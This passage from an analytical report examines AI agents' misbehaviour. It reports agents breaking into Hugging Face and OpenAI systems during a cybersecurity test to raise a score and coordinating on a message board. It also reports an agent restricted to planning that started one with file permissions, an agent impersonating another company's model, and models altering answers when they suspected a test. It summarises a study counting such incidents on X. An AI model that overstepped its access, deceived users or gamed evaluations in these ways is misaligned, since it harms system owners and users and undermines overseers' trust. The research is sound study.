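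The main coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once other agents found no connection between the company's systems and the test. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have had little reason to lose interest, but the coordinator's run ended shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Agents also compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, which the investigation did not cover, and their aims may have changed by then. Even if the agents only wanted a higher score, they still broke into Hugging Face, so a narrow aim does not limit the harm.

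The length of these plans fits the first view and is harder to reconcile with the third, which expects that forbidden actions will seldom build on one another. The third view relied partly on the argument that an agent pursuing a stray goal, unlike one doing an assigned task, gets no corrections.

The agents on the message board supplied such corrections themselves. They pointed out one another's false predictions, kept shared notes, and took over from any that went silent. If groups of agents can generally do this, the inconsistency of single agents offers much less protection than it appears to. But Hägele and colleagues made an exception for goals that training rewards, and getting a high score is clearly one. These incidents are therefore poor evidence that agents can sustain a goal that nobody gave them or rewarded.

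### Counting incidents in public use

Both of the largest incidents happened in cybersecurity tests. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in ordinary use by searching posts on X. The study, done for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with signs of misbehaviour or alarm and included an image or a shared conversation.

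A language model screened out most of the posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents that scored at least 5, of which 516 scored exactly 5. Only the attack on the software maintainer scored 8, and none scored 9. "Related behaviour" includes disobedience without concealment, so the count is much broader than scheming as defined earlier.

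Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold, and the researchers compared this with growth in the number of people talking about the subject.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

More discussion alone therefore can't easily explain the rise. But users may also be posting better evidence. A screenshot of an agent's commands can show exactly what it did, which a chat often leaves unclear, so a shift from chatbots to agents would produce more posts that score 5 or higher.

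Growth in use is harder to rule out. The number of incidents posted online depends on how much people use agents, how often incidents occur per unit of use, and what share of incidents users post. The next table shows what a 4.9-fold rise would imply about the rate of incidents per unit of use under different assumptions. The figures for use are invented, and the 1.7 in the last column comes from the growth in screened posts.

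| Assumed growth in agent use | Change in incidents per unit of use if users post the same share | Change if users post 1.7 times the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 times | 1.6 times | No real change |
| 5 times | No real change | 0.6 times |

Agent use among people who post on X quite possibly tripled over the five months, which included the release of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and of several models built for longer coding work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no figure for total use and acknowledge that they can't reliably track changes in models' inclination to misbehave. Their count is fairly good evidence that people are encountering this behaviour more often, but very weak evidence that any given model has become more willing to misbehave, since greater use alone could explain the increase.

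The incidents were mostly small. An agent restricted to planning started a second agent that had permission to change files, and another agent pretended for seven hours to be a different company's model. The more serious harms often look like mistakes, as when an agent misread an instruction to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. Nothing in the collection comes close to the coordination at Hugging Face, but confidential work inside companies seldom appears on X.

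In several transcripts, a model also treated a real conversation as a test and adjusted its answers. The earlier calculation of how evaluation awareness distorts measured rates assumed that models never suspect a test in deployment. If they often do, their behaviour in deployment will be closer to their behaviour in recognised tests than that calculation implied. It could also change as models become more suspicious, even if their inclinations stay the same.
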